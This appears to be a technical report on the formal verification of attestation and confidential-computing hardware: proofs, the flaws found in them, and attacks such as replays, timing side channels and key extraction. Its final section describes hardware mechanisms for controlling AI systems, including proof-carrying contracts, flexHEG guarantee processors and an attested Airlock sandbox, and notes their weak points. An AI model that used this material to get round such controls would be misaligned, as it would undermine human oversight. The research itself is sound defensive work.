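*Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on a Linux computer that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs receive, rewrite, filter and export each message. An attacker might try to alter one of these programs or its settings, or make a message skip a stage.

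When the computer starts, its TPM registers record the boot software and the security policies. The TPM lets MAESTRO's attestation manager use its signing key only if these registers hold the approved values, so a signature on later evidence also shows that the computer started correctly. The manager then makes four checks before it signs:

1. A tool called LKIM inspects the running kernel.
2. Another tool hashes the access-control policy.
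3. The settings of the email programs come next.
4. The email programs themselves are last.

This follows the bottom-up rule, since each item depends on the ones before it.

Thomas and colleagues also used Chase on a related phrase, in which a tool in a hypervisor measures the kernel, Linux's own integrity checker measures the attestation manager, and the manager measures the email system. They assumed that the attacker can't directly corrupt the hypervisor's tool or the integrity checker. Chase found that the attacker can escape detection by corrupting the manager, the kernel or both. Corrupting the manager alone works only after the integrity checker has measured it, and corrupting the kernel works only after the hypervisor's tool has measured it, so every attack requires a recent corruption. However, the phrase in the trial runs all its measurements from the attestation manager, so this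 result doesn't directly apply to it.

The trial also included simulated attacks on the configuration of every component except the hardware, and on most of the programs. The slides don't show how many of these attacks the system detected. In a fuller, later account, *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) report that the system blocks or detects the attacks in their threat model with a performance overhead of about 1.3 per cent. But they exclude attacks that exploit two weaknesses they found in the standard Linux mechanisms. They consider such attacks difficult and recommend changes to remove both weaknesses.

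LKIM also limits the result. Its designers aimed to catch the vast majority of the changes that an attacker could use to keep control of a kernel. If it misses one, the attacker can control the kernel beneath the attestation manager, and later checks may report whatever the attacker chooses, in the correct order and with a valid signature.

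## Verifying attestation in server processors

MAESTRO's attestation manager depends on the kernel beneath it, just as a cloud customer's virtual machine (VM) depends on a hypervisor that someone else runs.

Suppose the valve's safety rule becomes too complicated for the controller's small chip. The operator moves the proof checker to a VM on a rented server, and the controller opens the valve only when that VM sends a signed approval. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the hypervisor could alter the checker in memory. A confidential-computing processor prevents this and signs evidence of what the VM contained when it started.

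### How the processors isolate a VM

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) contrasts Intel's TDX, which relies on one central piece of privileged firmware, with AMD's SEV-SNP, which spreads the work over several hardware mechanisms. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) combines simple hardware checks with firmware.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
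|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the hypervisor out | Memory encryption, and firmware called the TDX Module | Memory encryption, and a table of which VM owns each page of memory | A hardware table that assigns each 4-kilobyte block of memory to a "world", and firmware that separates the VMs |
| What signs the evidence | An enclave supplied with the platform | A security coprocessor | Firmware signs for the VM, and separate hardware signs for the platform |
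| What the customer has to trust | The processor, the TDX Module, the attestation enclaves and Intel's keys | The processor, the coprocessor and its firmware, and AMD's keys | The processor, two pieces of firmware, the signing hardware and its maker's keys |

Intel's older SGX protects an enclave, which is part of one application, instead of a whole VM.

Encryption alone isn't enough to protect memory, because a hypervisor that can't read a page can still replace it with an old copy, such as one from before the operator tightened the pressure limit. AMD's first version of SEV had this kind of weakness. SEV-SNP added the ownership table, which protects memory even from a hypervisor that controls the page tables (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

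In all of these designs, the hypervisor still controls when a VM runs, so it can stop the checker altogether. The valve controller therefore has to respond safely when messages from the checker stop.

### Three claims behind the word "verified"

A vendor who calls such a processor "formally verified" could mean any of these:

- **Isolation:** the design prevents the host from reading or changing the VM.
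- **Protocol:** the attestation verifier accepts only genuine, fresh evidence.
- **Firmware:** the code on the chips that customers buy matches the model in the proof.

The operator needs all three proofs. If isolation fails, the hypervisor can alter the checker after the processor has measured it. If the protocol fails, the processor may be protecting the wrong program. If the firmware differs from the model, the other two proofs may not apply to her server.

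### Isolation: the Trusted Abstract Platform

Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, gave isolation a precise definition. Let ⟦*e*⟧ be the set of runs that program *e* can have according to its own code, with one run for each sequence of inputs. A platform provides secure remote execution if every run of *e* on it belongs to ⟦*e*⟧ and the attacker sees only what a stated observation function allows. They divide this into three properties:

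- **Secure measurement.** Two programs have the same measurement exactly when they start in the same state. Programs that start in the same state also behave identically on identical inputs.
- **Integrity.** Take two runs of one program, π₁ and π₂, with the same starting state and inputs, and let the attacker act differently in each. The program's state *E* and output *O* must still match at every step *i*: *E*(π₁[*i*]) = *E*(π₂[*i*]) and *O*(π₁[*i*]) = *O*(π₂[*i*]).
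- **Confidentiality.** Take two runs in which the program's secrets may differ, but the permitted observations and the attacker's actions are the same. The attacker's own state *A* must match at every step: *A*(π₁[*i*]) = *A*(π₂[*i*]).

Secure measurement is easy to get wrong. Suppose the checker has two empty pages, one for the pressure limit and one for intermediate results. If the host could map both pages to the same physical memory, the intermediate results would overwrite the limit without changing the program's hash. The platform must therefore refuse to launch an enclave whose pages overlap in physical memory.

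The researchers proved the three properties for an idealised processor, the Trusted Abstract Platform. They then showed that models of SGX and of Sanctum, an open-source design from MIT, refine this platform. In a refinement, each step of the detailed model corresponds to one step of the ideal processor or to none. An attack on the detailed model would therefore also work on the ideal processor, which the proof rules out.

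The result depends on what the attacker can observe:

| What the attacker observes | Sanctum | SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Memory outside the enclave | Secure | Secure |
| That memory, and which of it is in the cache | Secure | Not secure |
| All of the above, and the enclave's page tables | Secure | Not secure |

Other software can learn which memory an SGX enclave uses through the cache they share, and the operating system can learn it by reading the enclave's page tables. SEV-SNP would probably leak this information through the cache too, since Singh's AMD presentation, *SEV SNP*, lists a standard cache attack among those SEV-SNP doesn't prevent.

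The models and proofs total 9,085 lines in the verification language BoogiePL, including 935 handwritten annotations. The tools check them in 260 seconds. Boogie handles only properties of single runs, so the researchers put two copies of the machine into one program to check properties of two runs.

The proof establishes little about SGX's attestation because it assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signatures and that SGX measures enclaves correctly. It also covers only one processor core and leaves out memory encryption. The SGX model follows Intel's programming manual, so the proof would not reveal a processor that departs from the manual.

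### Firmware: Arm's prototype

Arm's design leaves much of the work to firmware, where a flaw could expose every protected VM. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) verifies an early prototype of that firmware in Coq. The firmware includes the Realm Management Monitor, which separates the protected VMs, called Realms, and a smaller monitor that switches the processor between worlds and updates the hardware's memory table.

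To verify isolation in CCA, Li and colleagues compared the firmware with an ideal machine in which each Realm has private memory and registers, and six rules determine when a Realm may share data. They proved that software gets the same data from memory and registers on both machines. A common definition of isolation, under which nothing the hypervisor does may affect a Realm's data, doesn't fit CCA because the hypervisor may take memory back from a Realm at any time. (A Realm that then tries to use this memory stops running, so it never reads altered data.) The ideal machine's description is only about 200 lines long, so a reviewer can read it and judge whether the theorem covers what a customer needs.

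The firmware has about 4,300 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has 20,600 lines of Coq. Along the way, the researchers found several bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed:

- The firmware returned control to the hypervisor without clearing some registers, which could still hold private data.
- The hypervisor could create two blocks of memory for one address in a Realm and swap them. On the operator's server, this might replace the safety rule while the checker was running.
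- Arm processors can reorder memory operations. Without a barrier between two of them, the firmware could reuse a list before it had finished clearing an entry.

The register leak shows why the C and assembly code need a joint proof. Li and colleagues mark every register whose content depends on the compiler as "unknown", and their method rejects assembly code that relies on such a register or passes it to untrusted software. VRASED's proof instead assumes that the compiler leaves registers clean.

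This is the strongest firmware result for any of these products, but about 600 lines of start-up code and the cryptographic library used for attestation are unverified. No verified C compiler for Arm existed, so the correctness of the machine code depends on an unverified one. The security theorem covers a Realm's confidentiality and integrity, but not whether its evidence is correct. It also excludes side channels and physical attacks.

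CCA hardware didn't exist yet, so the team ran the prototype on Arm's software emulator. CCA was still unavailable in production clouds in early 2026, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026). The proof doesn't automatically apply to later firmware. Columbia Engineering's *New computing architecture protects sensitive private data* reports that the researchers were working on ways to verify updates quickly. To check whether a platform runs verified firmware, a buyer can ask which version the latest proof covers and compare that version's hash with the one in the platform's evidence.

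### Protocol: what Intel left out

TDX evidence passes through several components. Sardar (2024), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, models the exchange like this:

1. The VM creates a key pair and hashes the public key together with the attestation verifier's nonce.
2. The TDX Module adds the VM's measurements. The processor authenticates the report with an HMAC, using a key *MK* that stays in the hardware.
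3. The VM sends the report through the untrusted host to Intel's quoting enclave.
4. The quoting enclave has the processor check the HMAC, then signs the report with an attestation key *AK*.
5. The attestation verifier checks the signatures, the nonce and the measurements.

Before any of this, the quoting enclave generates *AK*, and the provisioning certification enclave certifies it with a key specific to the processor. Intel certifies that key.

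Sardar's team included this preparatory phase in their model and found that Intel's published list of trusted components was too short. If only the listed components are trusted, an attacker can violate every property the team checked. The missing component appears to be the provisioning certification enclave. An attacker who controls it can have it certify his own *AK* and then sign evidence for any VM.

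The team also analysed Arm CCA. A second presentation by Sardar (2024) gives the results for both:

| | Integrity | Freshness | Key secrecy | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDX, with Intel's list of trusted components | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| TDX, with the corrected list | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| CCA, evidence about the platform | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| CCA, evidence about the Realm | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

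The TDX result exposed a mistake in Intel's documentation, not a way to break a TDX machine whose components all work correctly. Intel published the corrected white paper at the same URL as the original, so a security argument that cites it should give the date of the version used.

Authentication fails in every row, so the evidence doesn't establish which VM is answering. Some attested TLS designs have the same weakness. CCA's platform evidence probably fails the freshness test because it contains the Realm's public attestation key instead of the attestation verifier's nonce. The CCA model also assumes, according to *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing*, that the attestation verifier already has the platform's correct public key, so it doesn't cover how the verifier gets that key.

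Earlier work had also found problems in the documents. In 2020, Sardar and others modelled SGX's two attestation systems, EPID and its successor DCAP, which lets data centres run their own attestation services. According to Arm's summary of his talk on DCAP at the company's 2020 research summit, Sardar pointed out a few discrepancies in the existing literature. In *Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification* (2021), Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer reported subtle discrepancies in Intel's TDX specifications that could lead to design and implementation flaws.

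Researchers still describe TDX's signing key differently. Weerasena and colleagues write that TDX signs evidence with a global key managed by Intel and relies on Intel's online service. In Sardar's model, the quoting enclave generates the key on the server, which fits DCAP better. A model with one global key would have no step in which an enclave certifies *AK*, so analysing it would not reveal the mistake in Intel's list.

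### AMD's protocol and its isolation

Paradžik, Derek and Horvat modelled the commands that software uses to communicate with AMD's security coprocessor. Their paper, *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, covers attestation, key derivation, moving memory pages to disk and moving a running VM to another server. They proved most of the critical secrecy, authentication, attestation and freshness properties.

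They also found that nothing in this interface's messages identifies a particular machine. A malicious host might therefore be able to have a different machine's coprocessor answer a VM's request, so the evidence could describe the wrong platform.

Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, studied isolation rather than attestation. They modeled SEV and its extensions from public specifications in about 1,400 lines of Rosette, a language that uses an automatic solver. They assumed that the cloud provider had set up the platform correctly. The model satisfied all 14 confidentiality and 7 integrity properties. It failed a property requiring every VM to make progress, which cannot be guaranteed if the hypervisor controls scheduling.

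The published details give reason for caution. One property is meant to rule out decrypting a VM's memory with another VM's key, but the printed formula rules out decrypting it with the VM's own key. The check of page ownership assigns a page to VM number 42 and then tests whether a VM with any other number owns it. No hypervisor command runs in between, so the check establishes little more than that a table returns what the program stored in it. The check of launch order doesn't connect the sequence of steps to the modelled commands, and as printed it should fail immediately. The full code is public, and a reviewer should read it before treating the 21 passes as evidence that SEV-SNP isolates VMs.

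### Evidence from a GPU

The valve's proof checker doesn't need a GPU, but an AI system that writes the proofs might. A customer would then need evidence about both processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how each NVIDIA GPU combines a secret from the factory with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, much as DICE does. The attestation verifier checks a chain of five certificates and asks an online NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked. It also compares the GPU's report with reference values from another NVIDIA service, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains.

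Accounts differ on what happens after GPU attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the user sees the attestation result and can then choose to put the GPU into its ready state. If software in the VM makes that choice, faulty software could skip the check, so the customer would need to attest that software too.

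Protection also depends on the GPU model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts traffic to and from the CPU but not its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

Nobody seems to have published a formal proof of the complete GPU attestation process. The analysis of SPDM covers a protocol that NVIDIA uses, but not the firmware measurements, the reference values or how the GPU's evidence is combined with the main processor's. A complete model would need a binding property that rules out an attacker pairing good evidence from the customer's VM with good evidence from a GPU in another machine.

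### What researchers have shown for each product

Work on shipped firmware is scarce. Subramanyan and colleagues cite a verification of one aspect of a real implementation, how SGX handles simultaneous updates to shared data. Weerasena and colleagues report that Google's security review of TDX identified 81 possible avenues of attack and confirmed 10 flaws, though such a review can't prove that no others remain. They also cite a check of the TDX VM lifecycle by Witharana and colleagues.

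| | Isolation | Attestation protocol | Shipped firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Proved for a model, except against attackers who observe the cache or page tables | Formal models of EPID and DCAP | One aspect verified |
| Intel TDX | Lifecycle properties checked on a model | Three of four properties hold with the corrected list | Security review, no full proof |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Properties checked on a model, with doubts about the checks | Most critical properties proved; one design weakness | No published proof of AMD's firmware |
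| Arm CCA | Proved for prototype firmware | Realm evidence lacks authentication; platform evidence also lacks freshness | Proof covers the 2022 prototype only |
| NVIDIA GPUs | No published proof | SPDM only | No published proof |

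## Testing a proof against the real device

The flaw that allows the replay attack on Version A is about the simplest an attestation protocol can have, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) found it in Veraison, an open-source attestation verifier. Veraison's two schemes for TPM evidence checked the signature and the register values, but not whether the nonce was the one Veraison had sent, so a recorded quote passed a second time. Veraison also copied the nonce into its result, which made it look as if it had checked the nonce. The paper demonstrates the replay on one scheme and identifies the flaw in the other from its source code. A one-line patch and a policy rule fixed the tested scheme. Veraison's schemes for Arm CCA, AMD SEV-SNP and one family of small devices do check freshness.

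A proof about the protocol would not have revealed this flaw, because the protocol on paper includes the check. Finding the flaw required sending old evidence to the real program and seeing what it did.

### Attacking two designs that had proofs

Bognar and colleagues applied the same idea to hardware. They studied VRASED and Sancus_V, a version of Sancus with a proof that interrupts don't help an attacker learn a protected program's secrets. Both designs extend the OpenMSP430 processor and have public source code. The researchers looked for behaviour that each proof had ruled out or didn't cover, then wrote programs to exploit it and ran them in a simulator that reproduces the circuit's behaviour at every clock cycle. Every successful attack contradicted a property that the designers had proved.

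In a later talk, *Beyond the Surface*, Van Bulck (2024), one of the researchers, counts more than 16 mismatches and omissions across the two designs. This seems to be the only total available. His slide also cites a follow-up study, so the number may include flaws that the 2022 paper didn't report.

The project page by Bognar and colleagues lists three root causes: circuits that didn't behave like the model, models that left out something an attacker can do, and mistakes in the reasoning.

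One attack used DMA as a side channel. A DMA circuit and the processor can share a path to memory, so the time DMA accesses take may depend on what the processor is doing. A rule that stops DMA from reading secret memory doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker never reads that memory. A proof can rule out such a leak only if its model includes timing.

The mistakes in reasoning were probably in VRASED's proof, since several of Sancus_V's designers wrote in a 2024 paper that nobody had yet found such a mistake in their own proof. A reviewer should start with the parts of VRASED's argument that its designers did by hand.

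Bognar and colleagues published patches for the flaws in the code, but describe the patches as ad hoc repairs that don't address the causes or rule out further flaws. They also warn that designs built on VRASED, such as RATA, APEX and PURE, may have inherited its problems. They tested most of the attacks only on VRASED, and one on APEX's extension for secure peripherals. Anyone who builds on these designs, or on a later one such as *CASU*, should check which version of VRASED it contains and run the published attacks against it.

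### Seven mismatches in Sancus_V

Sancus_V shows how a circuit can depart from its model. It protects a program in an enclave, but other software can interrupt the enclave at any time. A processor finishes its current instruction before it handles an interrupt, so an attacker who measures the delay learns how long that instruction takes. If the two branches of a program contain different instructions, the delay can reveal which branch the program took, and therefore something about the secret that determined the choice.

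To prevent this, Sancus_V adds waiting time. In slightly simplified terms, if an interrupt arrives at the start of an instruction that takes *c* cycles, the processor waits another 6 − *c* cycles, so the total delay is always 6 cycles. The processor waits again when the enclave resumes.

The theorem compares an attacker *A* who can't interrupt the enclave with an attacker *A′* who can. For a program *T* and any two secrets *s₀* and *s₁*, it implies

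*A*[*T*(*s₀*)] ≡ *A*[*T*(*s₁*)] ⇒ *A′*[*T*(*s₀*)] ≡ *A′*[*T*(*s₁*)]

Here ≡ means the attacker sees no difference. A programmer whose program is safe without interrupts can therefore ignore them. The model is about 35 pages long, and its designers wrote the proof by hand.

Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list the seven mismatches that the 2022 study found:

| What the model assumed | What the circuit did |
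|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One took 7 |
| Returning from an interrupt doesn't slow the next instruction | The next instruction took one extra cycle |
| An enclave resumes once after an interrupt | Other software could resume it repeatedly |
| An interrupt handler can't restart the enclave it interrupted | It could |
| Only one enclave exists | Software could create several |
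| An enclave can't access unprotected memory | It could |
| An enclave can't change how interrupts work | It could |

The first two mismatches make the waiting time ineffective, because adding a delay cannot shorten 7 cycles to 6. An engineer can find such errors by timing every instruction in every relevant situation, which is more reliable than copying numbers from a manual.

The sixth involves an enclave writing to ordinary memory. The model forbids these writes, and the proof depends on that, because their timing can reveal which branch the enclave took. Suppose both branches write the same value, but one writes it slightly later. An attacker who can only wait for the enclave to finish sees the same value either way, but one who can interrupt it can check the memory at a point when only the earlier branch would have written.

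### New flaws after the repairs

Bognar and colleagues wrote a patch for each mismatch. To test the patches, Busi, Focardi and Luccio built ALVIE, a tool that learns a model from the circuit instead of using a handwritten one. It generates short programs for the enclave and the attacker, runs them on a simulator made from the circuit's Verilog code, and records what the attacker can observe. It uses these runs to build a state machine for each secret and each kind of attacker. A model checker then looks for differences that appear only when the attacker can use interrupts.

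ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches and confirmed that the patches for them worked. It couldn't test the seventh because it can't yet create several enclaves. Simple experiments took about an hour and complex ones a couple of days.

The tool can't try every program, so its guarantee is statistical. Before accepting its *r*-th candidate for a state machine, it compares that candidate with the simulator on

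⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *r* ln 2)⌉

random sequences of actions. With the settings ε = δ = 0.01, the first candidate has to survive 530 of them. A state machine that passes is, with probability at least 99 per cent, wrong on at most 1 per cent of sequences. But that 1 per cent is an average over sequences that the tool picks at random, and an attacker will look for the rare sequence that works. ALVIE is therefore better at finding flaws than at showing that none remain.

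It also found two flaws in the patched circuit. When an enclave broke a memory rule or asked for a reset, the circuit restarted immediately, whereas in the model, both actions raised an exception that other software could handle. An attacker could time an interrupt and see whether it arrived before the restart, which could depend on the secret.

Making the circuit follow the model seemed the obvious repair. But Busi, Degano and colleagues, in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, a 2024 paper whose team includes several of Sancus_V's designers, showed that the model itself was wrong. Their example is a program with two branches, each of which ends in a forbidden write:

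| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Two that do nothing (1 cycle each), then a forbidden write (4 cycles) | One forbidden write (6 cycles) |
| Exception without an interrupt | After 6 cycles | After 6 cycles |
| Effect of an interrupt in the first cycle | The interrupt handler runs | The exception replaces the interrupt |

Without interrupts, the branches look identical. With one, the attacker can tell them apart, which the theorem says is impossible.

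The repair starts the exception handler a fixed 6 cycles after the forbidden write begins. Branch 1 now raises its exception after 8 cycles and branch 2 after 6. This difference still reveals the secret, now even to an attacker without interrupts, so the program no longer counts as safe and the theorem doesn't cover it. Programmers have to avoid such branches. The paper recommends machine-checked proofs for models of this kind. A proof assistant would probably have exposed this mistake, but it wouldn't have revealed that a real instruction takes 7 cycles.

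### Six assumptions about hardware

Proofs about attestation usually depend on the six assumptions below, stated or not. The evidence for each assumption varies by device.

VRASED's axioms about addresses, interrupts and resets assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Tests on the real chip support this assumption, but a proof that the circuit follows the instruction manual supports it better. Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee secrecy, because manuals often leave out exact timing. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity microarchitectures as root of trust* explains that a processor without bugs can compute every result correctly and still reveal a secret through how long it takes.

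**The monitor sees every access.** The seven signals that VRASED's monitor watches are enough only if nothing can reach protected memory by another route, such as a debugging port or a second DMA circuit that a manufacturer adds later. An engineer can turn this assumption into a property and check it on the complete chip design:

G(*key memory read* → (*R* ∧ *D* ∈ *Key*) ∨ (*DMA* ∧ *DMAaddr* ∈ *Key*))

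Any counterexample the model checker finds is a route that the monitor can't detect. The check is harder than VRASED's own because it includes the processor and everything attached to the memory.

**The proof assumes that keys stay secret.** Physical attacks undermine this assumption even on expensive processors. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail, which can extract the attestation key from Intel machines that support SGX or TDX. The attack also defeats the protections of AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential computing. Evidence signed with a stolen key will still verify against Intel's certificates, and the authenticity lemma for Version B makes an exception for leaked keys. The operator therefore needs to know who can physically reach the machine and how quickly she can revoke its key.

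A hardware fault can break a proof's assumption that random numbers are random. CVE-2025-62626 affects RDSEED, the instruction that supplies random values to software, on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The 16-bit and 32-bit forms can return zero too often while reporting success, though the 64-bit form isn't affected. Nonces or keys built from the faulty forms are easier to guess, and checking the success flag doesn't reveal the fault.

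The damage from a faulty random number generator depends on how the protocol uses its output. A repeated nonce allows a replay, and a TPM that uses the same random *z* for two anonymous signatures reveals its secret *t*. Symbolic models miss both problems. Statistical tests can detect a generator that returns too many zeros, but they can't show that the output is unpredictable. For example, the encrypted values of a simple counter would pass most tests, but anyone with the encryption key could predict them all.

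A proof that assumes nobody can tamper with memory may not hold on a real device. SecurityWeek reports on BadRAM, an attack in which a memory module gives the processor false information about its size. It defeats SEV-SNP's memory protection with equipment that costs about $10, but the attacker needs physical access to the module. *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious hypervisor makes the security coprocessor and the main processor cores read different memory contents. The hypervisor can then read and change the memory of a virtual machine that has passed attestation. A model in which all parts of the chip always read the same memory contents can't represent this attack, however many isolation properties it satisfies.

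Model checking covers the circuit's description, so its results apply to the chip in the valve controller only if the chip matches that description. Synthesis tools, manufacturing and the supply chain can all introduce differences. A genuine chip can also misbehave under conditions its designers didn't intend. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a precisely timed voltage disturbance can make an unprotected device accept firmware with an invalid signature. The code that checks the signature may be provably correct, but the proof assumes the processor executes each instruction properly.

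### Checking the machine code on the circuit

Most program proofs cover only source code or a mathematical description of the instruction set, and assume that the compiler and the processor are correct. *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Rosemeyer, 2025) removes both assumptions by checking compiled code directly on the processor's circuit description.

CHERIoT-Ibex is a small open-source processor for embedded devices. Its programs can access memory only through capabilities, which are like seL4's except that the processor enforces them. A program can hold a sealed capability and pass it on, but only code with the right authority can unseal and use it. Rosemeyer studied the operating-system routine that unseals capabilities. The main requirement was that the routine must not leave its authority, or anything derived from that authority, where other programs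 could use it.

The method describes the routine's binary instructions as a sequence of events on the processor's signals, written in linear temporal logic. A commercial model checker then examines how the circuit executes them. It uses *k*-induction, which has two steps:

1. Check that the property holds for the first *k* steps.
2. Check that whenever it has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next step.

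Together these prove the property for runs of any length. Rosemeyer split the proofs into small lemmas, and the checking time then grew roughly in proportion to the length of the code.

The work exposed a real bug in the routine, which leaked a pointer to the unsealed object while handling an exception. Rosemeyer verified the routine completely but obtained only partial results for the code that switches between tasks. The properties also cover only what must never happen, so proving them doesn't show that the routine finishes its job.

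The same approach could replace several of VRASED's axioms about the processor and the compiler with checks, but it would be much harder to apply because VRASED's attestation routine runs for millions of cycles. The few unverified lines around the HMAC calls would be a sensible place to start.

### Leakage contracts

A leakage contract states what each instruction can reveal, for example through its running time or power use, which the instruction manual leaves out. One proof shows that the circuit reveals nothing beyond what the contract allows, and another shows that a program is safe on any processor that satisfies the contract. If the manufacturer changes the processor, only the first proof needs repeating.

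Engineers can also derive a contract by measuring the processor. Van Bulck describes a tool that does this for small processors. It generates all the instructions, records how each one behaves, and passes the results to a compiler and to a program that checks the finished binary. The tool would catch the 7-cycle instruction, but the contract would omit any behavior the tool didn't measure.

A finding of no leakage means little unless it names the leakage model used. *aLEAKator* (2025) describes a tool that checks masked programs by simulating the processor's circuit. Masked programs mix secrets with random values so that no single intermediate value reveals them. The developers removed leaks from several small programs one at a time until the tool found no more. For a full AES cipher, they settled for a C version that is secure in a simpler leakage model, because securing the assembly code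 would have taken too long.

### Open designs and physical inspection

The attacks on VRASED and Sancus_V were possible because the designers had published their source code, and the researchers thanked them for doing so. Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone examines it, but Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, did get an outside review. Two consultants from NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days on its read-only code and firmware. The developers fixed every flaw the consultants reported, including one found only during retesting of the fixes. Such a review is useful evidence about the code, but not about the chips manufactured from the design.

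To check a chip, an inspector can photograph its layers and compare them with the intended layout. This usually destroys the chip, so it works only on samples. If a fraction *p* of a large batch is bad and the inspection always recognises a bad chip, testing *k* chips finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one chip in a hundred is bad, inspecting 300 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. But an attacker who wants to open one particular valve needs to replace only one controller, and sampling will almost certainly miss it. The operator also has to protect the uninspected chips, both on their way from the factory and after installation.

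Petrie and Aarne, who propose a monitoring device for AI chips, distinguish two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if the aim is to discover cheating later. A tamper-responsive one disables the device before an intruder can extract keys or bypass the checks. The valve needs a tamper-responsive enclosure or a guard, because inspectors might not discover the tampering until after an explosion.

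### Questions to ask about a "formally verified" claim

1. **What exactly is the theorem?** Ask for the formula and the definitions it uses. Then write down the attack that worries you most and check whether the formula rules it out.
2. **Which version does it cover?** The answer should include the source code's version, the compiler and its settings, and the hash of the resulting binary. Compare that hash with the one in the device's evidence.
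3. **What did a tool check?** Rerun the proof files yourself. Make a separate list of the steps that people did by hand and have someone outside the project read them.
4. **Can the proof fail?** Use the same tests as for a protocol model: remove a protection to see whether the tool finds an attack, and look for a normal, successful run.
5. **What can the attacker do?** Compare the model with an independent list of attacks. The one from PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips, includes faulty initialisation, DMA misuse, reading out flash memory, flawed updates, bad random numbers, timing leaks and induced faults. For each, note whether the proof covers it, excludes it openly or never mentions it.
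6. **What supports each hardware assumption?** Acceptable answers are a proof, a test on the actual chip or a named organisation's endorsement. "The specification says so" is only a promise.
7. **Who has tried to break it?** Find out how long they had, what they could access and whether they tested the product or a prototype. Run any published attacks on the current version, including attacks on designs that it reuses.
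8. **What happens after an update?** The developers should rerun the proof and the attack tests for every release. If they don't, the claim applies only to the last version they checked.
9. **Does the receiving side do its part?** Send the attestation verifier an old quote, a wrong nonce, an unapproved hash and an empty report-data field. It should reject all four, and the control system should keep the valve locked each time.

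## Judging an attested device that checks proofs

Suppose the controller's maker has answered those questions to the operator's satisfaction. She now has good evidence that valve1 runs the certified checker, but she still has to decide whether that makes the valve safe. Several proposals for controlling AI systems depend on devices like hers and raise the same question.

### Three proposals

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. Without a proof of safety, a DNA synthesiser would not run and a drone would not take off. AI systems may write the proofs but not the proof checker. This is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.

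*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar device for AI chips, called a flexHEG. Each chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read whatever passes through. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. The guarantee processor can sign claims about the chip's work, for example that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train. It can also enforce rules by blocking computations that break them. These rules need not involve formal proofs.

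The hardware for flexHEGs still needs development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms of this kind and put on-chip metering of computation among those that still require research. Ansari considers a single guarantee processor easier to protect than security circuits spread across the chip, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody had published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through such a processor.

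The third proposal is the most similar to the valve controller. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) run an AI agent inside a sandbox called the Airlock. To use a tool, such as a payment service, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action respects an agreed contract. The Airlock checks the proof and then carries out the action itself. In their main example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family that has capped its spending at 2,000 euros. Anyone can host the Airlock, because both parties use remote attestation to check which build is running before they sign.

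### What each proof has to show

Suppose the valve lets gas into a tank with a pressure limit of 10 bar, and an AI system plans to open it for *t* seconds. The AI system receives the pressure rounded to the nearest half bar. The reading is 8 bar, so the pressure may be as high as 8.25 bar. While the valve is open, the pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar per second.

Time also passes while the AI system writes its proof and the controller checks it. In the meantime the controller repeatedly runs a control routine of its own, which keeps the tank safe between commands. Say the pressure can rise by 0.05 bar during each run, and the request allows for four runs. The AI system then has to prove that

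8.25 + 4 × 0.05 + 0.1*t* ≤ 10

so it can open the valve for at most 15.5 seconds. If the valve might stick open, the model has to include that possibility, and no command to open it will have a valid proof.

Leaving out the delay, Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof of this statement for a command *i* and a reading *v*:

∀ *s*: View(*s*) = *v* ∧ C(*s*) ⇒ (∃ *s′*: D(*i*, *s*, *s′*)) ∧ (∀ *s′*: D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) ⇒ C(*s′*))

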